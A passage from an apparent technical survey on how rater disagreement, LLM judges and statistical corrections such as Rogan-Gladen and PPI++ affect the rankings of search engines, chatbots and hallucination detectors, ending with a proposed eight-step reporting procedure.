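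In real data, nobody knows in advance how reliable each rater is. STABLEVAL starts with the majority labels, estimates each rater's error rates from them, uses those rates to recompute the labels, and repeats until the results settle. A rater's estimated reliability therefore depends on agreement with the other raters. If Ben and Cara often make the same mistake, the method may score Ana as the unreliable one. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes raters err independently.

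They tested stability by repeatedly removing random raters and recomputing the ranking. Of their four sets of human ratings, the one with the most disagreement came from 65 people who judged six chatbots' responses to MT-Bench questions. Pairs of raters agreed only 53% of the time. STABLEVAL's ranking was somewhat steadier than the others: the standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.197 with STABLEVAL, 0.223 with Dawid-Skene and 0.259 with majority vote. With all 65 raters included, the three rules ranked the chatbots in the same order.

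First place depended more on how the researchers counted ties. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 under five of six rules for converting the MT-Bench comparisons into scores, but GPT-3.5 led when a tie counted as a win. Their scores were too close for either order to be reliable.

STABLEVAL showed no benefit in the safety and factuality tests. On ratings of abusive conversations and of whether summaries were factual, all three rules gave perfectly stable rankings. Each test had only two systems, so only one pair could change order, and their scores were far apart. On a small set of medical summaries with two raters, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than the other rules (0.587 against 0.503). Majority vote and STABLEVAL also ranked different medical summary systems first, but those systems had only five and six summaries.

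A ranking can stay the same when a rater is removed and still be wrong, so Bonagiri and colleagues also ran simulations with known true scores. Dawid-Skene's scores were the closest to the truth in every setting. STABLEVAL usually beat majority vote, but it did worse with three labels per item, a common number in practice. Even when 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial, majority vote put 98.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 99.8% for STABLEVAL. The choice between these rules seems to matter much less for rankings than the choice of raters did in the translation study.

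### Whether disagreement is error or information

All three rules assume that each item has a true label and that raters sometimes get it wrong. On this view, human labels are the standard for judging automatic ones, and better labels come from more careful raters, clearer instructions and better ways of combining answers. The opposing view is that people often disagree because they have different values or experiences, so a single label discards part of what the researcher should be measuring.

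Suppose 30 of 100 raters belong to a group that a joke mocks. They find the joke demeaning, while the other 70 find it harmless. A majority vote labels it harmless. Dawid-Skene could make this worse. If the 30 regularly disagree with the rest about such jokes, it will tend to treat them as unreliable and give them less weight on other items too. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could hide genuine minority views.

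Disagreement can also come from conflicting goals. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A response that lists possible illnesses may be the most informative, while one that tells the user to relax may cause the least anxiety. Raters who are asked only which response is "better" have to decide how to weigh accuracy against reassurance, and their labels don't record that decision.

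Buyl and colleagues compare these raters to judges in court, who also weigh conflicting principles but work under established review procedures. In two human-preference datasets used for safety training, they found that raters often used their discretion arbitrarily. This complicates the case for treating disagreement as information, because a split vote may reflect different priorities, carelessness or both.

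One way to test whether raters' disagreement reflects a fixed difference in values is to give them more evidence or clearer instructions and see whether they converge. Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed much more often after discussing their labels, so much of their original disagreement did not come from fixed values, although some may have deferred to their colleagues. Agreement alone is also weak evidence of accuracy. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, two leading LLMs from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, three times the figure for the two human raters, but the LLMs' labels generally correlated only weakly with either human's.

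There is a strong case for judging factual errors by a single standard, because two raters who give different dates for the same event can't both be right. Evidence should settle such disagreements rather than a majority vote, so one rater who checks a reliable source should outweigh five who share a popular misconception. The same applies to serious translation errors, where professionals can check the meaning of the original.

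Preference labels should record how much raters disagree. If 60% of users prefer one response and 40% prefer the other, scoring a reward model only on whether it picks the majority choice ignores whether it predicted a close split. Human labels are the right standard for preferences, but only for the population the raters represent. They are a weaker standard for deception, because raters who see only the text can't observe what the model believed. Disagreement among raters may reveal an unclear definition of deception, but a majority vote can't establish the model's intent.

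Some questions about harm are factual, such as whether instructions for making a poison would work, and a chemist's label on these should count for more than a crowd's. Other questions, such as whether a joke is demeaning, depend partly on who is affected, so averaging the labels from different groups loses information. Many safety benchmarks put both kinds of question under one "harmful" label. A single rule for combining raters' labels will then suit some items and distort the results for others, and the ranking of an intervention that mainly reduces offensive jokes could depend on whose objections count.

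## Why rankings often survive disagreement over single items

People who disagree about many individual items can still rank the same systems in nearly the same order. The longest record of this comes from research on search engines, where human labelers have often disagreed for decades but their labels have mostly produced similar rankings.

### Search engines and their assessors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an annual competition called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Research groups run their search engines on the same documents and topics, and NIST pools the documents the engines rank highest. An assessor then marks each pooled document as relevant to the topic or not. An engine scores well if it puts relevant documents near the top of its results.

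Because relevance is partly a matter of opinion, Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether different assessors would have changed the ranking of search engines. Two more assessors relabeled documents for each of 48 topics. Two assessors agreed on only about 40% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. Voorhees then built many sets of labels by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic, and ranked the engines on each set. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.938, according to *Stability of Laboratory Tests*, a NIST slide summarizing the work, so only about 3% of pairs of engines changed order. Results were similar with other topics, other measures of search quality and other types of assessor. Two sets built this way share an assessor on about a third of the topics, so rankings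 from entirely separate assessors would probably agree a little less.

Two search engines can keep their order even when assessors disagree about many documents. Suppose each engine returns ten documents. A lenient assessor accepts six from engine A and four from engine B, while a strict one accepts only three of those six and two of those four. The assessors disagree on a quarter of the documents, and both engines score half as much under the strict assessor, but A still leads. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, stresses that an engine's absolute score has no meaning, because it changes with the assessor. On some topics a strict assessor will lower A's score more than B's, but this tends to average out over dozens of topics.

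Evaluations of question answering gave much the same result. In the 1999 competition described earlier, using one judge instead of three changed the order of only about 18 of 820 pairs of systems on average (a tau of 0.956). NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports that rankings from different sets of single-judge labels had an average tau of 0.963 with one another. The word-overlap program that Breck and colleagues tested did almost as well, but it had an advantage because the person who wrote its answer key had looked at the answers the judges accepted.

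*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on modern search engines. Eight researchers relabeled passages for 43 short queries, with two researchers per query. The queries came without explanations, and some were ambiguous. For example, "Dog day afternoon meaning" could be about the phrase or the film. Agreement with the original labels was poor, with Cohen's kappas of 0.11 to 0.19 on a four-grade scale and about 0.3 when the only grades were relevant and irrelevant. The search engine rankings from the old and new labels were still similar, with a tau of 0.88 to 0.90.

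Engines built on LLMs or trained on LLM outputs moved most in the rankings. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on this popular test have fitted some engines to the original assessors' opinions. The best engines now score 0.78 to 0.80 on it, where 1 is perfect. The researchers' own labels scored 0.76 to 0.81 when treated as a search engine's output. At that level, a higher score may just reflect a closer match to one person's opinion.

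### The dispute over LLM assessors

Human judging for one TREC competition, with 50 topics and more than 86,000 documents, took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000, according to Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*. In a pilot experiment, they found that the ranking based on LLM labels had a tau of 0.86 with the human ranking, but they still argued against replacing people. Upadhyay and colleagues found a tau of 0.89 on the 2024 competition with an LLM labeling tool called UMBRELA, and concluded that its labels could replace human ones.

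Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that much of this agreement comes from easy comparisons. They recalculated tau after removing the entries that people had ranked lowest:

| Entries compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | about 6% |
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 8% |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
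| Best 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

The entry that UMBRELA ranked first came fifth in the human ranking, and the entry that people ranked first came sixth in UMBRELA's. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites the 0.51 figure as a reason not to rely on automatic labels when comparing systems near the state of the art.

The drop to 0.51 doesn't prove that the LLM is a bad assessor. Good entries tend to have similar scores, so two sets of human labels would probably also agree less on the best 20 entries than on all 75. Clarke and Dietz don't report how much less. People had labeled only 27 queries, so some of the swaps are probably noise.

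Individual entries provide better evidence against the LLM labels. One scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's labels and 0.63 with human labels. A team from the University of Waterloo built another entry to exploit LLM labels. The team collected documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o judge them, and ranked them by those judgments. The entry came fifth with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human labels.

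Clarke and Dietz then simulated every entry using UMBRELA to reorder its results. Scores based on human labels improved, so the LLM's judgments were useful for searching. But tau between the UMBRELA and human rankings fell to 0.63 for the best 60 entries and −0.40 for the best five, where seven of the ten pairs were in opposite orders. Twelve entries scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. This is an extreme case because the entries used the same labels that later scored them. An engine that used a different LLM would probably gain less.

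In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) objects more generally that scoring search engines on an LLM's labels measures how closely they resemble the LLM, since both are deciding which documents are relevant. Even an engine that is better than the labeler cannot score higher than a copy of the labeler. If the labeler is wrong about 10 of 100 documents, a perfect engine matches 90 of the labels, while a copy of the labeler matches all 100 and ranks first.

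Some comparisons remain valid despite this ceiling. An engine that judges 80 of the documents correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the labeler's, would match about 74 labels, so the perfect engine still beats it easily. The ceiling matters most for methods that are about as good as the labeler or make the same mistakes. Soboroff acknowledges that the ceiling applies to human labels too, but he makes an exception for labelers with more information than the systems they score. A judge that sees the reference answer has this advantage over a hallucination detector that doesn't.

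Soboroff also describes a 2001 experiment in which he and two colleagues labeled randomly chosen pooled documents as relevant. Under these labels, the best engines looked like the worst. According to a later analysis, the random labels rewarded engines for finding the same documents as many other engines, so the best engines scored poorly because they found relevant documents that the others missed.

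A newer experiment is more favorable to LLM labels. In *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors from Brazil's federal audit court graded legal documents for 46 queries from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (relevant). Three LLMs graded the same documents, with and without first writing a rationale. Kappa between an LLM and an individual auditor was only 0.32 to 0.53, perhaps partly because the LLMs tended to give higher grades. In the auditors' combined grades, 63% of the documents were irrelevant, compared with 26% in GPT-5 mini's.

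The researchers then ranked 15 search engines using each set of labels. The table uses tau to show how closely each LLM's ranking matched the one from the auditors' combined grades. It has two columns because tau depends on whether the engines are scored by nDCG or recall. nDCG gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results, while recall is the share of all relevant documents that appear anywhere in those ten.

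| Labeler | Average error per document | Tau, nDCG | Tau, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with rationale | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 mini, with rationale | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Sabiazinho-4, with rationale | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

On nDCG, the labeler with the smallest error per document has the lowest tau (0.81), and the one with the largest error ties for the highest (0.92). That difference is only about six of 105 pairs, so the exact order of the labelers means little. But accuracy on single documents was a poor guide to which LLM would preserve the ranking.

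Fernandes and colleagues also found that some LLMs reproduced the combined ranking better than individual auditors did. Two of the auditors had a tau of only 0.54 on nDCG. But those two had left 87 and 99 of the 812 query-document pairs unlabeled, and search evaluations usually treat unlabeled documents as irrelevant. The experiment also didn't include an engine that used a prompted LLM to judge relevance, which caused the trouble in the 2024 competition. Eight of the 15 engines were versions of the same keyword search.

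### Experts, crowd workers and six chatbots

A ranking can also stay the same when experts and crowd workers disagree, as it did for the chatbots in Jha's *Whose Gold?*. The main dataset has 10,461 pairs of responses from six chatbots, and two experts and two crowd workers rated each pair. The two experts disagreed on half of the pairs, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. Even on these pairs, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting ties, and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time, but they ranked the six chatbots identically. In a smaller dataset, a benchmark's authors and recruited experts picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 cases and also produced identical rankings.

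The rankings could have matched because the disagreements canceled out, or because no two chatbots were close enough to swap. Jha checked this by measuring how much each chatbot's win rate changed between expert and crowd labels. The changes ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two chatbots swap places only if the difference between their changes is larger than the gap between them and favors the one behind. If the changes are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.9 × √2, or about 2.6 points after allowing for rounding. If they also follow a normal distribution, then

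chance of a swap = Φ(−gap / 2.6),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A gap of 4.3 points gives a 5% chance, so closer pairs have at least that chance of swapping. The actual gaps between neighboring chatbots were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping but kept its order.

Jha then estimated what would happen with more chatbots in the same 20-point range. If K chatbots are evenly spaced and each neighboring pair has a chance p of swapping, the chance of at least one swap is about 1 − (1 − p)^(K−1). The last two columns below extend the same calculation to the top two chatbots and to Kendall's tau:

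| Chatbots | Gap between neighbors | Chance of at least one swap | Chance that the top two swap | Expected tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | over 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

With 20 chatbots, some change in order is almost certain, although the expected tau is still high.

The calculation of these probabilities assumes that the changes in win rate are normal and independent, which can't be exactly true because one chatbot's win is another's loss. It also assumes that new chatbots and raters would produce changes of the same size. The standard deviation of the changes was estimated from only six chatbots, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.7 points. Finally, the calculation assumes that new chatbots fall within the same range as the current ones. If the new chatbots extend that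 range, the gaps will shrink less.

Jha notes that even spacing is the most optimistic assumption, because real leaderboards have clusters of similar models. The formula gives about a 0.6 chance that the order changes, instead of 0.28, when it uses the actual gaps between the six chatbots. Jha supports the calculation with the fact that randomly resampling the real data also changed the order in 28% of cases, but this match with the evenly spaced estimate is probably a coincidence, because the resampling used the real, uneven gaps. The exact probabilities are therefore unreliable, but fitting more models into the same range still makes swaps more likely.

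The ranking also depends a little on how researchers resolve split votes. Jha tried five approaches on the main dataset, and four left the expert and crowd rankings identical. The fifth, a hypothetical rule that resolved every split in favor of the first response, lowered tau to 0.47 and moved four of the six chatbots. Jha calls this an artifact, because the labels favored the second response 1.78 times as often as the first. But a researcher could choose such a rule without noticing the imbalance.

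Position affected LLM judges much more. Jha's three judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. In another test, one judge gave the same verdict on only 47% of items when just its output format changed. The change moved 146 verdicts from the first response to the second and only three the other way. Errors like these mostly cancel in a ranking if every chatbot appears equally often in each position. But they remain in the individual labels, so a stable ranking is no evidence that the labels are good enough to train a reward model.

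### Gaps, numbers and favoritism

A ranking stays the same under new labels when the gap between each pair of methods is larger than the difference in how much their scores change. Comparing more methods makes it more likely that at least one pair is too close to keep its order. Labeling errors that favor particular methods are especially likely to change the ranking because they shift some scores much more than others.

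The same calculation helps explain why hallucination detectors changed rank so easily in *The Illusion of Progress*. For Mistral on NQ-Open, replacing ROUGE labels with the judge's labels lowered the six detectors' AUROCs by 0.07 to 0.27. These drops have a standard deviation of 0.08, so the difference between two detectors' drops has a standard deviation of about 0.11. The largest gap between neighboring detectors under the judge's labels was only 0.08. The average gap was about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the difference, compared with about 1.5 times for Jha's chatbots.

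The detectors would still have changed rank with more questions, because a larger sample doesn't reduce the mutual bias between ROUGE and some of the detectors. Voorhees similarly recommends a small, fair set of labels for search tests over a larger one that may be biased.

The assessors in Voorhees's experiment had no particular connection to any of the search engines, which helps explain why their disagreements had so little effect on the rankings. An LLM judge is in a similar position when none of the compared methods resembles it. If one method is built on a similar LLM, the judge may rank the methods less reliably, even if it ranked older methods well.

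### High tau with a different winner

Tau can stay high even when the best method changes, because it weights every pair equally. The 75 entries in the 2024 search competition form 2,775 pairs. If the leader drops to fifth and the other entries keep their order, only four pairs change order and tau falls by 0.003. The Waterloo entry's fall from fifth to 28th would lower tau by less than 0.02 on its own.

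According to Fernandes and colleagues, Voorhees treats rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 as equivalent. Two rankings of 75 entries with a tau of 0.9 put about 139 pairs in opposite orders, which is enough to reverse the order of the top 17 entries while leaving the rest unchanged.

The disagreements in that competition were also concentrated near the top. The tau values that Clarke and Dietz report imply that about 150 pairs were in opposite orders. Pairs among the best 20 entries make up 7% of all pairs but about 30% of those disagreements. The 15 weakest entries appear in more than a third of all pairs, and 1% or 2% of these were in opposite orders. Adding weak methods to a comparison can therefore raise tau without improving the labels. A researcher who includes several crude baselines when testing a new detector may get a reassuringly high tau.

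A low tau can be misleading too. Suppose one of six detectors works well and the other five are close to chance. If new labels reverse the order of those five, tau is −0.33, although the same detector ranks first under both sets of labels. Soboroff mentions versions of tau that give more weight to the top of the ranking, and one that counts a swap only if the two systems differ significantly. Reversing the five weak detectors would barely affect the first kind and might not affect the second at all.

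## Correcting judge labels with a small human sample

An LLM judge can label thousands of responses at little cost, while people often have time for only a few hundred. If both label the same small sample, researchers can see how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. They can then correct the judge's overall figures for the full set, such as a harm rate or an accuracy score, but they still won't know which of its other labels are wrong.

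### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Rogan and Gladen published one such correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It inverts the formula for measured rates given earlier. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that the judge correctly passes, or 1 − FPR, so Youden's J equals TPR + specificity − 1. The formula then becomes

measured rate = J × true rate + 1 − specificity,

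and solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / J.

For accuracy scores, TPR is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

The earlier intervention example, where harm fell from 25% to 20% but seemed to rise, makes a good test:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
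| Measured harm rate | 23.75% | 30% |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| J | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Corrected harm rate | (0.2375 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 25% | (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 20% |

The correction recovers both true rates, but only because the example supplies the judge's exact error rates. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from the labeled sample, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose that researchers report the corrected rate with a confidence interval that reflects both the test set and the labeled sample. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the squared standard error is

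[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² × t(1 − t)/m₁] / J².

Here p is the measured rate on n responses, θ is the corrected rate, t is the TPR and s is the specificity. The labeled sample contains m₁ truly positive responses and m₀ truly negative ones. Extra judge labels shrink only the first term. Because the formula divides by J², halving J roughly doubles the width of the interval.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the votes as the labeled sample. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average error in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they can only separate chatbots with very different win rates.

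### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. Its refined version, PPI++, estimates the true rate as

human mean on the sample + λ × (judge mean on the test set − judge mean on the sample),

where each mean is a share of positive labels and the weight λ sets how much the judge counts.

Suppose that people and a judge both label 200 randomly chosen answers from the test set. People accept 52% of the sample, while the judge accepts 61% of the sample and 60% of the full test set. With a weight of 0.625, the estimate is 0.52 + 0.625 × (0.60 − 0.61), or 51.4%. The judge is too lenient, but it is equally lenient on the sample and the test set, so the subtraction removes the leniency. The remaining difference suggests that the sample contains slightly more right answers than the full set, so the estimate falls below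 52%. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased.

The weight should be larger for a better judge. For yes-or-no labels and a large test set, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the best weight as approximately

λ = J × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)].

The weight of 0.625 comes from a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones (J = 0.6), on a test set where half the answers are right. With that judge and unlimited judge labels, the formulas give these interval widths for 200 human labels:

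| Use of the 200 human labels | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 18 points |
| Human labels alone | 14 points |
| PPI++ | 11 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when it does better. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, its accuracy has to exceed about 85%, even in the most favorable case, where half the answers are right. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Newer judges may not do much better on Arena, because single votes are so noisy.

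PPI++ improves on human labels alone more easily. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Poulet et al., 2026) gives a rule of thumb that PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the example, R² is 0.375, so 125 human labels with the judge are about as good as 200 without it.

The improvement isn't guaranteed in small samples, because researchers also have to estimate the weight. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of human labels.

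### Reusing one system's labels for another

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labeled sample and the test set contain different shares of right answers. Suppose the same judge labels a new test set where 90% of answers are right. It accepts 84%, understating accuracy by 6 points, whereas it overstated accuracy by 10 points when half the answers were right. Subtracting the old 10-point error would give 74%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct value, (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.90. The correction works as long as the judge's chance of accepting an answer depends only on whether the answer is right.

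That property makes it tempting to label one system's responses and reuse the judge's error rates for every other system, which Fiedler calls shared calibration. But when two systems share the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel, leaving

corrected gap = measured gap / J.

Dividing by a positive J can't change the sign of the gap, so shared calibration can't undo a rank reversal, and it makes a gap in the wrong direction larger. In the intervention example, using the "before" error rates for both conditions increases the false rise from 6.25 points to 8.3.

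Fiedler tested these corrections on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions whose answer key took the place of human labels. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct one. A random third of the questions formed the labeled sample. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

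| Method | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key (true gap) | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the raw labels put the wrong model ahead. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and it also accepted more than 60% of each model's wrong answers. J, the difference between these two acceptance rates, was therefore 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Shared calibration used only Qwen's labels, so it divided the false gap between the models by about 0.38, making it 2.6 times as large. Separate calibration removed that bias, but dividing by 0.09 magnified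 the sampling error so much that the interval was too wide to be useful.

PPI++ gets the sign right because it gives a weak judge little weight and relies mostly on the answer key. Its estimate of the gap is still three times too large, and its interval excludes the true value. This seems to be due to an unlucky sample. The published error rates imply that Gemma answered 193 of the 239 sampled questions correctly and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points. PPI++ with all of those labels gives 14.2 points, so the judge's labels didn't help. The overestimate was similar with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, but the sample was the same, so this isn't independent evidence against PPI++.

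In math, the models were nearly tied, but the raw labels and shared calibration both put Qwen ahead with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ correctly showed no clear difference. It used no more answer-key labels than shared calibration because it used labels for both models' answers to half as many questions.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference in J between systems, as warning signs. Both were clear warning signs in biology but not in math, where J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even equal values of J don't make shared calibration safe. In the intervention example, J is 0.75 before and after, but TPR rises by 10 points and specificity falls by 10, which is enough to reverse the result. Fiedler's checklist also includes TPR and specificity, which would reveal the problem.

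Raw labels can also give the right gap by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overstated each model's accuracy by about 39 points. The two errors almost canceled, so the measured gap was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6.

Calibrating the judge separately for each system takes a lot of human labeling when researchers compare many systems. With the judge from the PPI++ example and independent samples, 200 human labels per system give a margin of error of about 8 points on the gap between two systems. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 480 labels per system, or 4,800 for ten systems.

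### Detectors and whole rankings

Detectors need fewer labels than interventions, because competing detectors all score the same answers and one labeled sample serves them all. But researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, and the formulas above correct only rates. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the method to AUROC. Their estimate is

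The corrected AUROC equals AUROC from human labels on the sample + weight × (AUROC from judge labels on all answers − AUROC from judge labels on the sample).

This correction can remove mutual bias. The length detector from the earlier example had a true AUROC of 0.5 but scored 0.83 on flawed labels. It would also score about 0.83 on the flawed labels in a random sample, so the difference in parentheses would be close to zero and the estimate would be near 0.5, the AUROC from human labels.

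The method also works when the labeled sample is unrepresentative, provided that every answer had some chance of being selected and the researchers know that chance. They give more weight to the labeled answers that were less likely to be selected. A human check that overrepresents conflicts between labelers, like the one in *The Illusion of Progress*, could produce a corrected ranking of the detectors if the selection chances were known.

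Zou and colleagues tested their method on simulations and wine-quality data, so its performance on hallucination or lie detectors is unknown. Their guarantees apply to large samples, and the simulations without selection effects used 1,000 or more labeled items, more than most of the human checks of hallucination labels described earlier included.

Other methods correct a whole ranking, mainly of chatbots. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) uses prediction-powered inference to give each model a rank set, a range of positions with a guaranteed chance of containing its true position. Rank sets can be very wide when human votes are scarce. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 math leaderboard on which the top model's rank set ran from 1 to 29.

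Sargent and colleagues propose PP-Rank, which combines human votes with a judge's predictions and accounts for the way websites often use earlier votes to decide which chatbots to compare next. In simulations with ten chatbots and 10,000 votes, PP-Rank recovered the exact ranking in 35.7% of trials, compared with 28.6% for votes alone. PPI++ assumes that the labeled comparisons are a random sample. When the simulated website concentrated on the leading chatbots, the 90% intervals from PPI++ almost never contained the true gap for at least one pair of chatbots.

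A reward model supplied the votes in these simulations. Its preferences are probably more consistent than real users', so the judge may have helped more than it would in practice.

In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) used 100 human labels and an LLM judge to pick the best of three variants of a production system. A live A/B test confirmed the choice, with a 4% increase in daily sales. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, since a random pick would have been right a third of the time.

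### Testing whether an LLM can replace a rater

Researchers can also test whether an LLM can replace a human rater. The Alternative Annotator Test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the LLM agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater does. The Statistical Turing Test checks whether agreement within a group of raters stays about the same when the LLM replaces one of them. Both require the same people to label every item, which is often impractical with crowd workers.

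*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its test repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one label per item with the LLM's. It compares Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, with and without the replacement. By default, the LLM passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. If human alpha is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40, so the 10% limit is a drop in alpha of 0.04.

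The allowed loss grows as human agreement falls, so a useless LLM could pass on a task where people barely agree. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass when human alpha was below about 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. They find that about 100 items are often sufficient.

They tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of LLM and dataset passed. The number rose to 95 when each LLM used its best prompt for each dataset, though trying several prompts also gives an LLM more chances to pass by luck. One of the image datasets had known answers. On that dataset, 9 combinations of LLM and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

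Passing the test is weaker evidence when the LLM will replace all the human raters, because two of the three labels in each test panel still come from people. The test also pools all the items, so an LLM could pass while making most of its mistakes on one system's responses. This kind of differential error can change the ranking of interventions. Running the test separately on each system's responses would make such errors easier to detect.

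### Dependence on the human labels

Replacement tests and corrections both treat human labels as the standard, despite the disputes over whose judgments should count and what raters should be asked. If raters count every refusal as a hallucination, the judge's totals will also include those refusals as hallucinations after a perfect correction.

Fiedler's experiment has a version of this problem, although its standard is an answer key. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the key shows only whether the final letter was right. When a model reasons badly but guesses the right letter, a judge that follows its instructions rejects the reasoning, which counts as an error and lowers J. The corrections estimate how often each model picks the right letter, so the raw labels might be a better measure of how often it reasons correctly. More answer-key labels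 wouldn't change that.

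## How to report a ranking across label sources

Researchers have no agreed standard for reporting how far a ranking depends on its labels. In early 2026, NIST sought comments on a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A later guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, note that researchers typically choose a judge's prompt, rating scale and model by intuition.

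Individual papers do recommend parts of a procedure. Together with the relabeling studies, they suggest eight steps:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the construct | Published recommendation |
| 2. Choose the label sources, prompts and thresholds before seeing any ranking | Published recommendation |
| 3. Label the same outputs with every source | Published for LLM judges, synthesis for other sources |
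| 4. Show each method's score and rank under each source | Published recommendation |
| 5. Give paired bootstrap intervals for the gaps between methods | Published recommendation |
| 6. List the pairs of methods that change order, and rank only the rest | Synthesis |
| 7. Have people check a sample of disputed and undisputed items | Adapted from medical testing |
| 8. Release the prompts, thresholds and each rater's labels | Published, except for separating the raters |

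"Synthesis" means that a step follows from the evidence on relabeling, but no guideline cited here recommends it in that form.

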